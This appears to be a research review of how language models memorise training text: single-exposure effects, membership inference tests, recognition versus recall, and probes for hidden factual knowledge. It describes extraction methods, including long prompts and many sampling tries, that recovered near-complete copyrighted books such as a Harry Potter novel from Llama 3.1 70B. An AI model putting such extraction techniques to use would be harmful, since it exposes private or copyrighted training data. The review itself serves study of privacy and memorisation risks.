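Documents inserted before update 4,000 had an average peak effect of 0.0843 nats per token, of which 21 percent remained at the end. For those inserted after update 20,000, the peak was 0.0217, but 82 percent of it remained, so both groups finished at about 0.018. The true peaks were probably higher, because the first saved version of the model came an average of about 500 updates after a document was inserted.

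The two groups ended up level because of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. It fell steadily to zero during mid-training, so early documents left a stronger trace, but more training followed to weaken it. Someone who tested only the finished model would see almost no effect of timing and might wrongly conclude that the model forgets nothing.

When a text appears in training matters more under other learning-rate schedules. *Unmasking the Secret Code* reports that, with a constant learning rate, the median exposure score was 3.68 for codes planted early in training and 13.29 for those planted late. In another model, whose learning rate fell during training, later codes left weaker traces. Wei and colleagues found that, at the end of training, their smaller models had no measurable memory of texts inserted only in the first quarter.

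The evidence suggests that models forget because later updates overwrite what earlier ones stored, rather than because they run out of room. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) tested this on a search system in which a language model answers a query with a two-part code for a web page. When the amount of training after a page was the same, models that learned 32 million pages retained the first part of each code as well as models that learned 8 million. How much they forgot depended on the sum of the learning rates over all later updates, and the number of updates alone predicted it poorly.

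In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that when Pythia models trained on other text, the changes to their weights weakened their memory of repeated passages. This interference explains why the models needed so many repetitions to memorise those passages.

Recall fades less if some of the old text stays in the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compared a model before and after further training on a mixture that was one third old text. Given the openings of old documents, the model copied at least 50 tokens in a row from its training data in 13.6 percent of outputs before the further training and 11.4 percent after. Recall fell much faster in Orhan's retention test, where the new text included none of the study sentences. But the two results are not directly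 comparable, because passages that a model can copy at such length have often appeared many times in its training data.

Post-training, which turns a trained model into a chatbot, did not erase the traces either. Banaei and colleagues put both the rerun model and its twin through the official post-training for OLMo 2 1B. Training on example answers reduced the average effect to 70 percent of its earlier size. The effect rose to 90 percent after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and was 89 percent after reinforcement learning.

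However, individual documents became harder to identify, with AUC falling from 0.767 to 0.697. The effects in individual pairs before and after post-training correlated at only 0.32, so many of the documents with the strongest traces at the end did not have the strongest traces before.

### Why the two experiments differ

The most obvious difference is that Orhan asked which of two sentences a model had seen, while the 3.8 percent figure comes from judging documents one at a time against a common threshold. That threshold was especially difficult for short documents to reach because unseen arXiv papers had such large gains. With a separate threshold for each source, Banaei and colleagues caught 16.5 percent. When they also adjusted for the noise in each document's score, they caught 31.4 percent.

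Orhan compared raw losses from a single model. When Banaei and colleagues used raw loss alone, the AUC was 0.519, which corresponds to only about 52 percent correct in a choice between two documents. Their higher figure, the 85.4 percent of pairs in which the inserted document gained more, depends on the twin and so is not directly comparable with Orhan's scores. The results of the two experiments are therefore further apart than that figure suggests.

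Model size doesn't explain this gap. The largest model that Wei and colleagues trained, with 8 billion parameters, had a raw-loss AUC of only 0.53 to 0.54 on texts inserted once. Orhan got very high accuracy from nearly all his models, some of them far smaller.

Orhan tested sentences rather than whole documents, which by itself should have lowered accuracy, because recognition gets harder with fewer tokens. When Banaei and colleagues scored only the first 16 tokens of arXiv papers, AUC was 0.587. It rose to 0.726 with 4,096 tokens, and including the rest of the paper made almost no difference. StackExchange posts, which are short, did have a higher AUC than arXiv papers (0.962 compared with 0.718), but one exposure had about the same average effect on both. The posts did better because their scores varied less from one document to another.

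The delay before the test probably explains part of the difference. Orhan tested recognition straight after the study phase, whereas most documents in the OLMo experiment were followed by thousands of updates before the test. The effect on the early documents peaked at 0.0843 nats per token, about the same as the effect of four copies measured at the end of training. An immediate test would therefore have caught more of them, but even with four copies and the twin, Banaei and colleagues caught only 41 percent of arXiv papers.

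In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and showed them a 194-token passage once, when the learning rate was at its highest. Fifty updates later, the loss on the passage was about 0.04 nats lower than in models that had seen a different passage instead. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. For one of the two passages they tried, the test was sensitive enough to detect the original effect if it had lasted. So in ordinary training, even a test soon after the model sees a text may find only a small trace of it.

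The remaining difference is the strength of the exposure. Orhan ran about 20,000 training runs to find the learning rates and batch sizes that gave the best memory, and his updates during the study phase used only study sentences. In the OLMo rerun, an average update used 512 chunks of text, about one of which came from an inserted document, and nobody had chosen the learning rate to help the model memorise it.

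Orhan's exposures were strong. After a single pass over random word strings, the models gave those strings a higher probability than ordinary English sentences they had not seen. In the model he examined more closely, ordinary English had also become less probable. Comparing raw losses gets nearly every pair right only if the effect of exposure outweighs most differences in predictability between sentences. An exposure that makes nonsense more probable than real sentences is strong enough to do that.

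Other experiments confirm that the learning rate affects how much a model retains. *Octen-WebGR* compared two training runs that used the same examples in the same order. Each run saw one set of examples once and then had nearly the same amount of further training. Accuracy on that set improved by 6.2 percentage points in the run that saw it when the learning rate was 79 percent of its maximum, but by only 0.3 points in the run that saw it at 35 percent. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models memorised more private details during fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised set of texts) when the learning rate was higher or the set was smaller.

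The role of batch size is less clear. *Octen-WebGR* found that the model learned more from examples when the batch size and learning rate both doubled. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), larger batches increased verbatim recall, mostly for passages the model had seen more than 32 times. One might expect larger batches to reduce recall, because each document contributes only a small part of the update. Orhan found that many learning rates worked about equally well if he adjusted the batch size to match.

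He repeated the experiments on the briefly trained copy of GPT-J to check whether his findings would apply during ordinary training. The results were much the same, and he concluded that the findings probably hold for a large part of a model's initial training. But he changed only how much training the model had already had. He still trained it on the sentences under the same kind of tuned conditions, so the results don't show what a single exposure does when the text is one small part of an ordinary batch.

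## Can text be memorised and yet never come out?

A model can memorise a passage and still be practically unable to write it. The best evidence comes from novels. Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, gives some passages a far higher probability than comparable prose it hasn't seen, yet nobody could obtain them by sampling within the age of the universe. Experiments on small models also suggest this, but the evidence that those models had memorised the texts is weaker. It is harder to show that a passage can never come out, because a different prompt may produce it.

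### Texts that a membership test finds but sampling doesn't

In a 2025 study of strong membership tests, Hayes and colleagues looked for both recognition and recall of the same texts. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web pages. Most served as reference models for LiRA, which compares a model's loss on a text with the losses of models trained with and without that text. In the main experiments, they trained each model on its texts only once, using about 20 training tokens per parameter, a standard ratio in research on efficient training.

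LiRA beat guessing at every model size, but its AUC stayed below 0.7. The best result was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model scored only 0.553. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by 0.2 percent. However, training a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes through the data raised its AUC to 0.797.

A later version of the paper, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, reports that randomness in training makes many of the test's decisions about individual texts "statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip". The test may classify the same text as seen after one training run and unseen after another.

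Hayes and colleagues tested recall in the 140-million-parameter model for comparison. From a pool of about 14 million texts, they took the 1,000 that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training texts. The model had trained on 713 of these. They calculated how likely the model was to continue the first 50 tokens of each text with the next 50, and found no meaningful probability of this for any training text. Even the one easiest to produce would take about 230,000 tries for a 90 percent chance of appearing once.

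They report a negative log-probability of about 5 for that easiest text. The two figures agree only if the logarithm is base 10, which makes the generation probability, q, about 10⁻⁵. Log-probabilities more often use natural logarithms. In that case, q would be 0.0067 and about 340 tries would be enough, which would weaken the conclusion considerably. Even if q is 10⁻⁵, the tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.79, so greedy decoding might produce the passage on the first attempt.

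The other 287 texts were false alarms. Half the pool was training text, so a random ranking would have put about 500 training texts in the top 1,000, rather than 713. If seen and unseen texts are equally likely to rank high by chance, about 287 of the 713 did so, and only the remaining 426 or so ranked high because the model remembered them. The model therefore retained something of many texts that it would not write, but nobody can say with confidence which ones.

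How the texts were chosen also matters. LiRA gives a low rank to a licence notice that any model can predict, even if the model under test writes it out easily. The finding is about the texts that LiRA ranks highest, so the model might still reproduce some of the rest of the 7 million training texts.

### How much room a model has for one text

A model with 140 million parameters has little room to memorise millions of web pages. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the capacity of small models by training them on random strings, which contain nothing to learn except the strings themselves. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. For ordinary text, they measure memory against a reference model that stands for what is predictable anyway:

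bits memorised = log₂(probability under the model / probability under the reference model)

A ratio below 1 counts as zero bits. On this scale, the earlier 50-token passage, with an average token probability of 0.3 against a baseline of 0.2, takes up about 29 bits. Raising its average to 0.9, where 450 tries would be enough to produce it, would take about 108 bits, so recognition needs far fewer bits than recall.

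By this estimate, the 140-million-parameter model could store about 500 million bits. It was trained on 2.8 billion tokens, so it had about 9 bits for each 50-token passage even if it used its whole capacity to memorise particular texts. We would therefore expect it to be able to reproduce almost none of its training text. But 9 bits is an average, and a model can store far more about a text that appears many times in its training data. The result therefore applies to web pages that a small model was trained on once, and is only weak evidence about a popular novel in a model 500 times the size.

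Morris and colleagues also compared membership tests with extraction. They trained small models on 64-token pieces of web text, after removing duplicates. The membership score was always higher than the extraction rate, and in some cases it was 0.97 while the extraction rate was zero.

One number was always higher partly because the two are on different scales. Guessing gives a membership score of 0.5 (the score is F1, which combines how many "seen" verdicts are right with how many seen texts the test finds), while an extraction rate can fall to zero. But a score of 0.97 is still very good recognition. These models were also trained on their texts many times. On the schedule used for the random strings, a model with a million training texts would have been trained on each about 2,000 times. The lack of recall in such cases probably came from limited capacity rather than limited exposure.

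With very small training sets, the models completed every text from its first 32 tokens. As the sets grew, the extraction rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate for texts the models had never seen, so the remaining "extractions" were ordinary successful predictions.

Morris and colleagues also fitted a curve that uses a model's capacity and the size of its training set to predict how well membership tests will score. The curve was fairly accurate for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, predicting scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 where the observed scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For models with 100 or more training tokens per parameter, which include essentially all current models, it predicts that membership tests will do no better than guessing.

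That prediction applies to the average text and to tests that use raw loss. OLMo 2 1B, the model in the single-exposure experiment by Banaei and colleagues, had about 4,000 tokens per parameter. Raw loss was indeed close to useless there, but comparing the model with a twin still revealed a trace.

Recognition can be far better in a model of the same size if it trains on less text. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with three passes over small collections of 128-token texts. Their test reached an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99. On one collection of news articles, it identified 82.6 percent of training texts at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. When they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, it identified 1.5 percent.

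The signal was strongest at tokens that greedy decoding would have got wrong, so even recognition this good need not mean recall.

### Why the matched comparison limits false claims

None of these experiments establishes how high a probability must be to count as memory of a particular passage. The matched comparison in Cooper and colleagues' 2026 paper provides a rule, which is that the passage must score higher than nearly all of a set of comparable unseen passages. The test's p-value is known as a conformal p-value, and it comes with a guarantee.

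Suppose there are 999 unseen passages and the tester accepts a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The passage being tested then has to beat the tenth-highest unseen score. If the model has never seen this passage either, and the passage is comparable with the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 ranks, so its chance of reaching the top ten is 1 percent. Because the argument uses only ranks, the scores don't have to follow a bell curve, as they do in the version of LiRA described earlier.

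The guarantee covers only one passage at a time. A tester who checks 1,000 unseen passages should still expect about ten false claims.

Anything that raises the scores of seen and unseen passages equally also raises the score needed to show memorisation. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier method that searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a given sentence. On Llama 2 13B, it worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model's training. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this method's success is not evidence that it did.

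### Short endings on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Given 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next ten exactly in 7.54 percent of the training passages. It also did so in 1.84 percent of the unseen passages, so the false-positive rate was about a quarter of the rate for training passages.

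A tester who looked only at training text would have counted the whole 7.54 percent as memorised. The comparison doesn't identify which matches are false, and an ending may be both memorised and easy to predict. But ten matching tokens are weak evidence of memorisation.

With 50-token endings, the model completed only 0.74 percent of the training passages. The measured false-positive rate was 0.04 percent, an overestimate because the one supposedly unseen passage that the model completed turned out to contain text from the training data.

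In one comparison that scored endings by their probability, longer endings came out less often but gave more evidence of memorisation. A 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, while a 50-token ending needed only about 9 in a million. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent, the share of training passages above the false-positive floor was 1.06 percent for the short endings and 2.64 percent for the long ones.

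### Novels that no one could sample

Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a book by the same author published after the training cutoff. They scored overlapping 50-token passages throughout each book, using the preceding 50 tokens as the prompt. They then used the highest score in each unseen book as the threshold for the book paired with it.

First they had to remove quotations from the unseen books. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which was paired with *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the model's training data.

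The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. The table shows how much of three books lay in passages above their thresholds, and how much still did when the thresholds were 100,000 times higher.

| Book | Above its threshold | Above 100,000 times its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

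In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage passed, which is no evidence of memory. If the model had seen neither book of a well-matched pair, the highest-scoring passage would be about equally likely to come from either, so we would expect a stray passage above the threshold, but not more than half of a novel.

There is no p-value here because the passages are not a random sample and the threshold depends on a single unseen book. Another book might give a higher threshold. In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues found one passage in an unseen novel with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, though with longer prompts. The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was 10⁻²¹, so the last column of the table shows the result with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁶ instead. Most of the book is still above it.

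A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ per try would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand tries a second, those tries would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. It would be odd to call such a passage extractable, so the definition in Cooper and colleagues' 2026 paper also requires near-certain generation within a realistic number of tries.

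For example, text could count as extractable if 100,000 tries give a 95 percent chance of producing it. By that standard, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, or 18.7 percent if small differences in wording are allowed. About 56 percent of the book is therefore memorised but not extractable verbatim. This is the strongest evidence so far of recognition without recall for training text.

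The limit of 100,000 tries is a choice, and the definition allows methods other than sampling if they take about as much effort. In the experiment with the 140-million-parameter model, the easiest text had a 10⁻⁵ chance of appearing on each try, or about a 63 percent chance over 100,000 tries. It falls short, but by much less than most passages in *The Da Vinci Code*.

### Why a failed test doesn't show absence

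A passage that fails the matched comparison may still be memorised, because the prompt may have been a poor cue. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. When they prompted the model with 50 tokens at a time, the passages it would reproduce at least once in a thousand tries covered about 12.5 percent of the novel. With 800 tokens of preceding text, such passages covered nearly 80 percent.

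Longer prompts make any text somewhat easier to predict, but that does not explain the increase, because the figure for *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the model's training, stayed at zero for every prompt length, apart from the copyright notice. Much of *Beloved* was available in Tulving and Pearlstone's sense, but not accessible with the shorter prompt.

More context doesn't bring out everything. The gains from adding it levelled off for most of the books in the training data, and parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power* could not be extracted at any context length. Those parts may not have been memorised, or they may need some other cue.

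Whether a memorised text comes out also depends on how tokens are chosen. Cooper and colleagues note that passages with a probability of about one in a thousand under sampling can sometimes be produced by other methods in a single attempt, with small differences in wording. Anyone who claims that a text will never come out therefore has to specify the prompts, the method and the number of tries.

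### Books that come out almost whole

Some books are easy to extract from a model. The 2025 study tested 14 open models on 200 books. Most of the models had memorised very little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

With 50-token prompts, about 96 percent of the Harry Potter book lay in passages that the model would produce at least once in a thousand tries, and 43 percent lay in passages that it would produce at least half the time. Starting from only the first few words of chapter one, and with some help at the chapter breaks, the model wrote nearly the whole 304-page book. The similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

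An average would hide this. The same model reproduced only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, the collection of pirated books the researchers took their titles from. It had memorised less than half a percent of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel also in Books3. Pythia 12B, a smaller model also trained on Books3, could produce less than half a percent of Harry Potter.

Popularity probably explains part of the difference. Well-known books exist in many copies and are quoted all over the web, so the same sentences appear many times in a model's training data. Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it still reproduced a few parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama.

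### Text that comes out without having gone in word for word

Models can also write passages that did not appear verbatim in their training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found about 150,000 training sequences, each 50 tokens long, that a model with 1.6 billion parameters could complete from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 percent of them.

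Near-copies explain most of this. Liu and colleagues found a close variant in the data for every surviving sequence they looked up, which the deletion had missed because of some small difference. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five tokens in a row with a target sequence, the new model completed only about 1 percent of the targets, and a larger share of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model composing the missing text creatively.

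Boilerplate is especially likely to survive in this way. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B and found that many of the sequences the model could complete were software licences and similar standard text. These texts exist in many slightly different versions.

Liu and colleagues also showed that the near-copies need not look much like the original. They fine-tuned models on altered versions of a recent article, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original, and the models could then complete the article almost or entirely word for word. Larger models generally did this better.

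These results make it risky to infer from a model's output that one particular document was in its training data. They are weaker evidence against memorisation itself. Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained on a near-copy of a text has in effect been trained on the text, so in a fair comparison the unseen passages must exclude near-copies of training text as well as exact copies. On that view, most of the 40 percent is recall of text that was in the training data in a slightly different form. The Roman numerals are an exception, as is the counting example from Ghosh and colleagues.

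## Do models hold facts that they fail to state?

Researchers test a model's memory for facts, rather than passages, by asking it questions. When an answer is wrong, the model either never learned the fact or learned it but failed to produce it. Recent experiments suggest that strong models make many errors of the second kind, at least on facts from Wikipedia. It is less clear whether a better cue would get the model to produce these facts.

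### Encoded facts and known facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test called WikiProfile to tell the two kinds of error apart. It covers 2,150 facts, each connecting two items in a Wikipedia article, such as Oasis and the Boardwalk, the club where the band played its first gig.

To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers give it the article, cut off after the words "Oasis played their first gig on 14 August 1991 at", and let it finish the sentence. In a second task, they replace the unfinished sentence with a question about the venue. The text resembles what the model was probably trained on but does not contain the answer. They sample eight answers to each task and count the fact as encoded if more than half the answers to either task are right.

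The test for knowing a fact is harder, because the model no longer sees the article and has to get more than half its answers right on each of four questions. Two are versions of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and two are versions of the reverse, "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A model recalls a fact if it has encoded it and knows it. Each question also has a multiple-choice version, which tests recognition.

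Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with and without thinking, the text a model writes before its answer. They always measured encoding with thinking turned off, so that a model could not work out the answer. The table shows the percentage of facts in each category for five of the models.

| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Not encoded, but known with thinking | Neither encoded nor known |
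|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98 percent of the facts, and GPT-5 had encoded 95 percent. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 percent of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34 percent. With thinking, these figures fell to 11 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 12 percent for GPT-5, compared with about 18 percent for GPT-5.2. The larger of the two Gemma models had encoded far more facts than the smaller one, but it also failed to recall more of the facts it had encoded.

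Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four out of four. Suppose a model had a 90 percent chance of passing any given question, independently of the others. It would count as encoding 99 percent of the facts and knowing 66 percent, which is not far from GPT-5's results. So a model may sometimes state a fact that counts as unrecalled. Among the encoded facts that GPT-5 did not recall directly, it failed in both directions on only about a quarter. On about half, it failed only when the question was reversed.

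The encoding test might also make answers too easy to guess, because a paragraph about a band narrows down the possibilities. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that should be hard to guess, and the smallest Gemma model passed on only 14 percent of them, so the text doesn't simply reveal the answer. But stronger models are also better at guessing, and the study has no equivalent of the matched comparison, which would test them on facts they could not have encountered.

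### Rare facts and reversed questions

The models had particular trouble recalling rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the articles with facts from the most-viewed fifth. GPT-5 had encoded 90.7 percent of the rare facts and 98.4 percent of the popular ones. But it directly recalled only 52.9 percent of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 77.8 percent of the popular facts it had encoded.

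Earlier research usually attributed errors about rare facts to a model's limited capacity. For GPT-5, poor access to encoded facts now seems to be the larger problem. That is less true of Gemma 3 27B, which had encoded only 65.4 percent of the rare facts and 88.1 percent of the popular ones, so many of its errors about rare facts probably come from missing knowledge.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". On WikiProfile, models show this weakness in recall but not in recognition. When asked about encoded facts, GPT-5 answered 83.0 percent of direct questions correctly and 74.0 percent of reversed ones. In the multiple-choice versions, it answered 86.0 percent of direct questions correctly and 90.7 percent of reversed ones. Nine of the 13 models did better on reversed than on direct multiple-choice questions,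 but Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse (95.1 percent on reversed questions and 97.4 percent on direct ones).

In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for Google Research, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that the reversal curse "is a recall problem". In their view, a model that recognises the reversed answer must have the link in both directions and merely fails to retrieve it in one.

Passing a multiple-choice test does not show that a model can link a club to the band that first performed there as well as the band to the club. When "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from Oasis and use the forward fact, that the band first played at the Boardwalk. The options therefore give it a better cue than the open question, which does not mention Oasis and requires the model to get from the club to the band. A model can also pass a multiple-choice test by inference, without remembering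 the fact at all.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse. They found that these methods worked only if training made the model predict the item that the reversed question asks for. Even in models that could answer in both directions, they found little sign of a single stored fact, and the two directions looked more like separate entries. If so, models fail some reversed questions because they lack the knowledge, and the results on rare facts are better evidence than these failures that models hold facts they fail to state.

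### What thinking adds

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall of encoded rare facts by 26 points and of encoded popular facts by 16. It also cut the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they could not recall without thinking, but only about 5 to 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded.

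Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that thinking mainly retrieves stored facts rather than deriving new ones. They acknowledge that derivation would produce some of the same pattern, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to work it out. But each WikiProfile question asks for a single fact, so there is usually little to derive.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can run with thinking on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted the questions on which at least one answer was right. Thinking raised this number for every model and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on one set of questions. Questions labelled as needing several steps benefited no more than simple ones.

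Two experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest two separate causes. In the first, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the model apparently benefits from extra computation even when the text has no useful content. But the repeated sentence never helped as much as real thinking, and on one set its benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens.

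In the second experiment, the researchers listed the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, deleted any statement that gave the answer, and gave the list to the same model with thinking off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking. Stating related facts seems to help the model recall the answer, much as going over where you last met someone can help you remember their name. However, some lists may still have mentioned the right answer in passing, which would have turned part of the task into recognition.

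The models also listed candidate answers while thinking, which resembles the search in the two-stage theory of recall. This might explain why thinking helps so much with reversed questions, because a model that has written down several bands can check each one in the forward direction.

When the model's self-cueing produced false facts, its final answer was more likely to be false. Current training may also neglect this skill. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling models to think step by step improved their recall of facts but not their mathematics. Rewarding a model for correct answers to trivia questions raised its score on the trivia test by 9.9 percent, but raised its score on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, by only 0.6 percent.

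### Right answers that never come out

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) took another approach and checked the tokens that a model had ranked just below its first choice. A model might name Seattle as the capital of Washington state while also giving a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia. For Llama 3 8B, the top token matched the right answer on 17.2 percent of general-knowledge questions, and at least one of the top five tokens did on 57.9 percent.

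These figures are weak evidence. Tao and colleagues counted a token as a match if it shared three consecutive letters with the answer, so "England" would match "Poland". A second result is more convincing. When they blocked the answer "unsure", which their prompt allowed, the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on questions about the best-known subjects rose from 11.2 to 23.0 percent.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a stricter measure, which defines knowledge as ranking right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they collect many possible answers, score them all and calculate

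K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

This is the AUC for a single question. The result depends on whether the scores are external or internal. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of writing "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers train to judge answers from the numbers a model computes while processing them. If the probe ranks answers better than any external score does, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

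One of their questions was who makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The generation probability ranked the right answer higher in three of these pairs, the probability of "True" in five, and the probe in all eight.

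They used 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40 percent higher in relative terms (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The gap was 14 percent for Llama 3 8B, 48 percent for Mistral 7B and 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5 percent.

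For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the sampled answers for these questions. In 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2 percent when they counted only cases where the model's probability of generating the right answer was below 1 percent.

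This is recognition without recall for facts, although the recognition is done by a probe, a classifier that researchers trained. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have been 32.0 percent if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

The probe could not have learned the answers in training, because its training questions shared no names with the test questions. Nor had it merely learned to spot answers that the model was likely to give. Its examples of right answers were the model's own first choices, so a probe that worked this way would have given very low rankings to answers that the model never produced.

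It is harder to rule out that the probe responds to general plausibility. An answer containing "Volvo" fits a question about a Volvo bus whether or not the model has stored anything about that bus. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports this problem in a different task, judging whether statements follow from given premises. A small model answered yes to all 1,200 questions and got half right, while a probe got 89.8 percent right, but much of the probe's success came from how plausible each statement was in itself. In *Inside-Out*, the model itself had produced most of the wrong answers, which should make plausibility less useful to the probe, though it could still explain some of the probe's success.

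### How the gap arises

None of these studies controlled how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, but Davidson and colleagues did in *The Future of Facts*. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each of 150 invented facts, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", and trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences alone. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to produce the answers and to judge proposed answers, some right and some wrong. The models learned to judge answers before they could produce them.

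At one stage of training, models could judge proposals well above chance while producing almost no right answers. With more passes, production usually caught up, although one small model, Phi-4 Mini, still had a gap at the end. The training loss could fall steadily throughout, so someone watching it would not have noticed the gap open or close. One likely reason judging came first is that it takes a single choice between true and false, whereas producing an answer such as "Hoibalbali" takes several correct tokens in a row.

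Davidson and colleagues also replaced the answers in the training sentences and continued training. The models began producing the new answers and practically stopped producing the old ones, but they accepted both when asked to judge them. A recognition test can therefore detect a fact that has disappeared from a model's answers.

To test whether larger models behave the same way, the researchers asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about events from 2002 to 2024 with different amounts of media coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The models could neither produce answers about the least-covered events nor judge whether an answer was correct. With more coverage they could judge answers, and with more still they could also produce them. They never reached that last stage for lottery numbers.

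Some of this apparent gap comes from guessing, which works half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never when the answer is a basketball score. Averaged over the three subjects, GPT 5.4 produced 45 percent of the answers and judged 73 percent of the proposed answers correctly. A model that could produce 45 percent of the answers and guessed at random on the rest would judge 72.5 percent correctly. The largest Gemini 3 model produced 65 percent and judged 83 percent correctly, where the same guessing would give 82.5 percent. These averages are therefore no evidence that the models recognize facts they fail to recall.

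Basketball games from around 2013 are better evidence. GPT 5.4 produced half of the scores and judged 84 percent of the proposed scores correctly, as expected if it had learned 68 percent and guessed the rest. But a rough idea of the score may sometimes be enough to reject a wrong one, since the wrong scores differed from the real ones by up to ten points. The experiments with invented facts, where models produced almost none of the facts, are stronger evidence.

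Raising the models' reasoning effort hardly changed how many answers they produced. The WikiProfile results seem to conflict with this, possibly because Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, while Davidson and colleagues compared more thinking with less. The type of fact may matter too. Someone trying to remember where Oasis first played can think of Manchester clubs, but few related facts would help them recall a closing share price.

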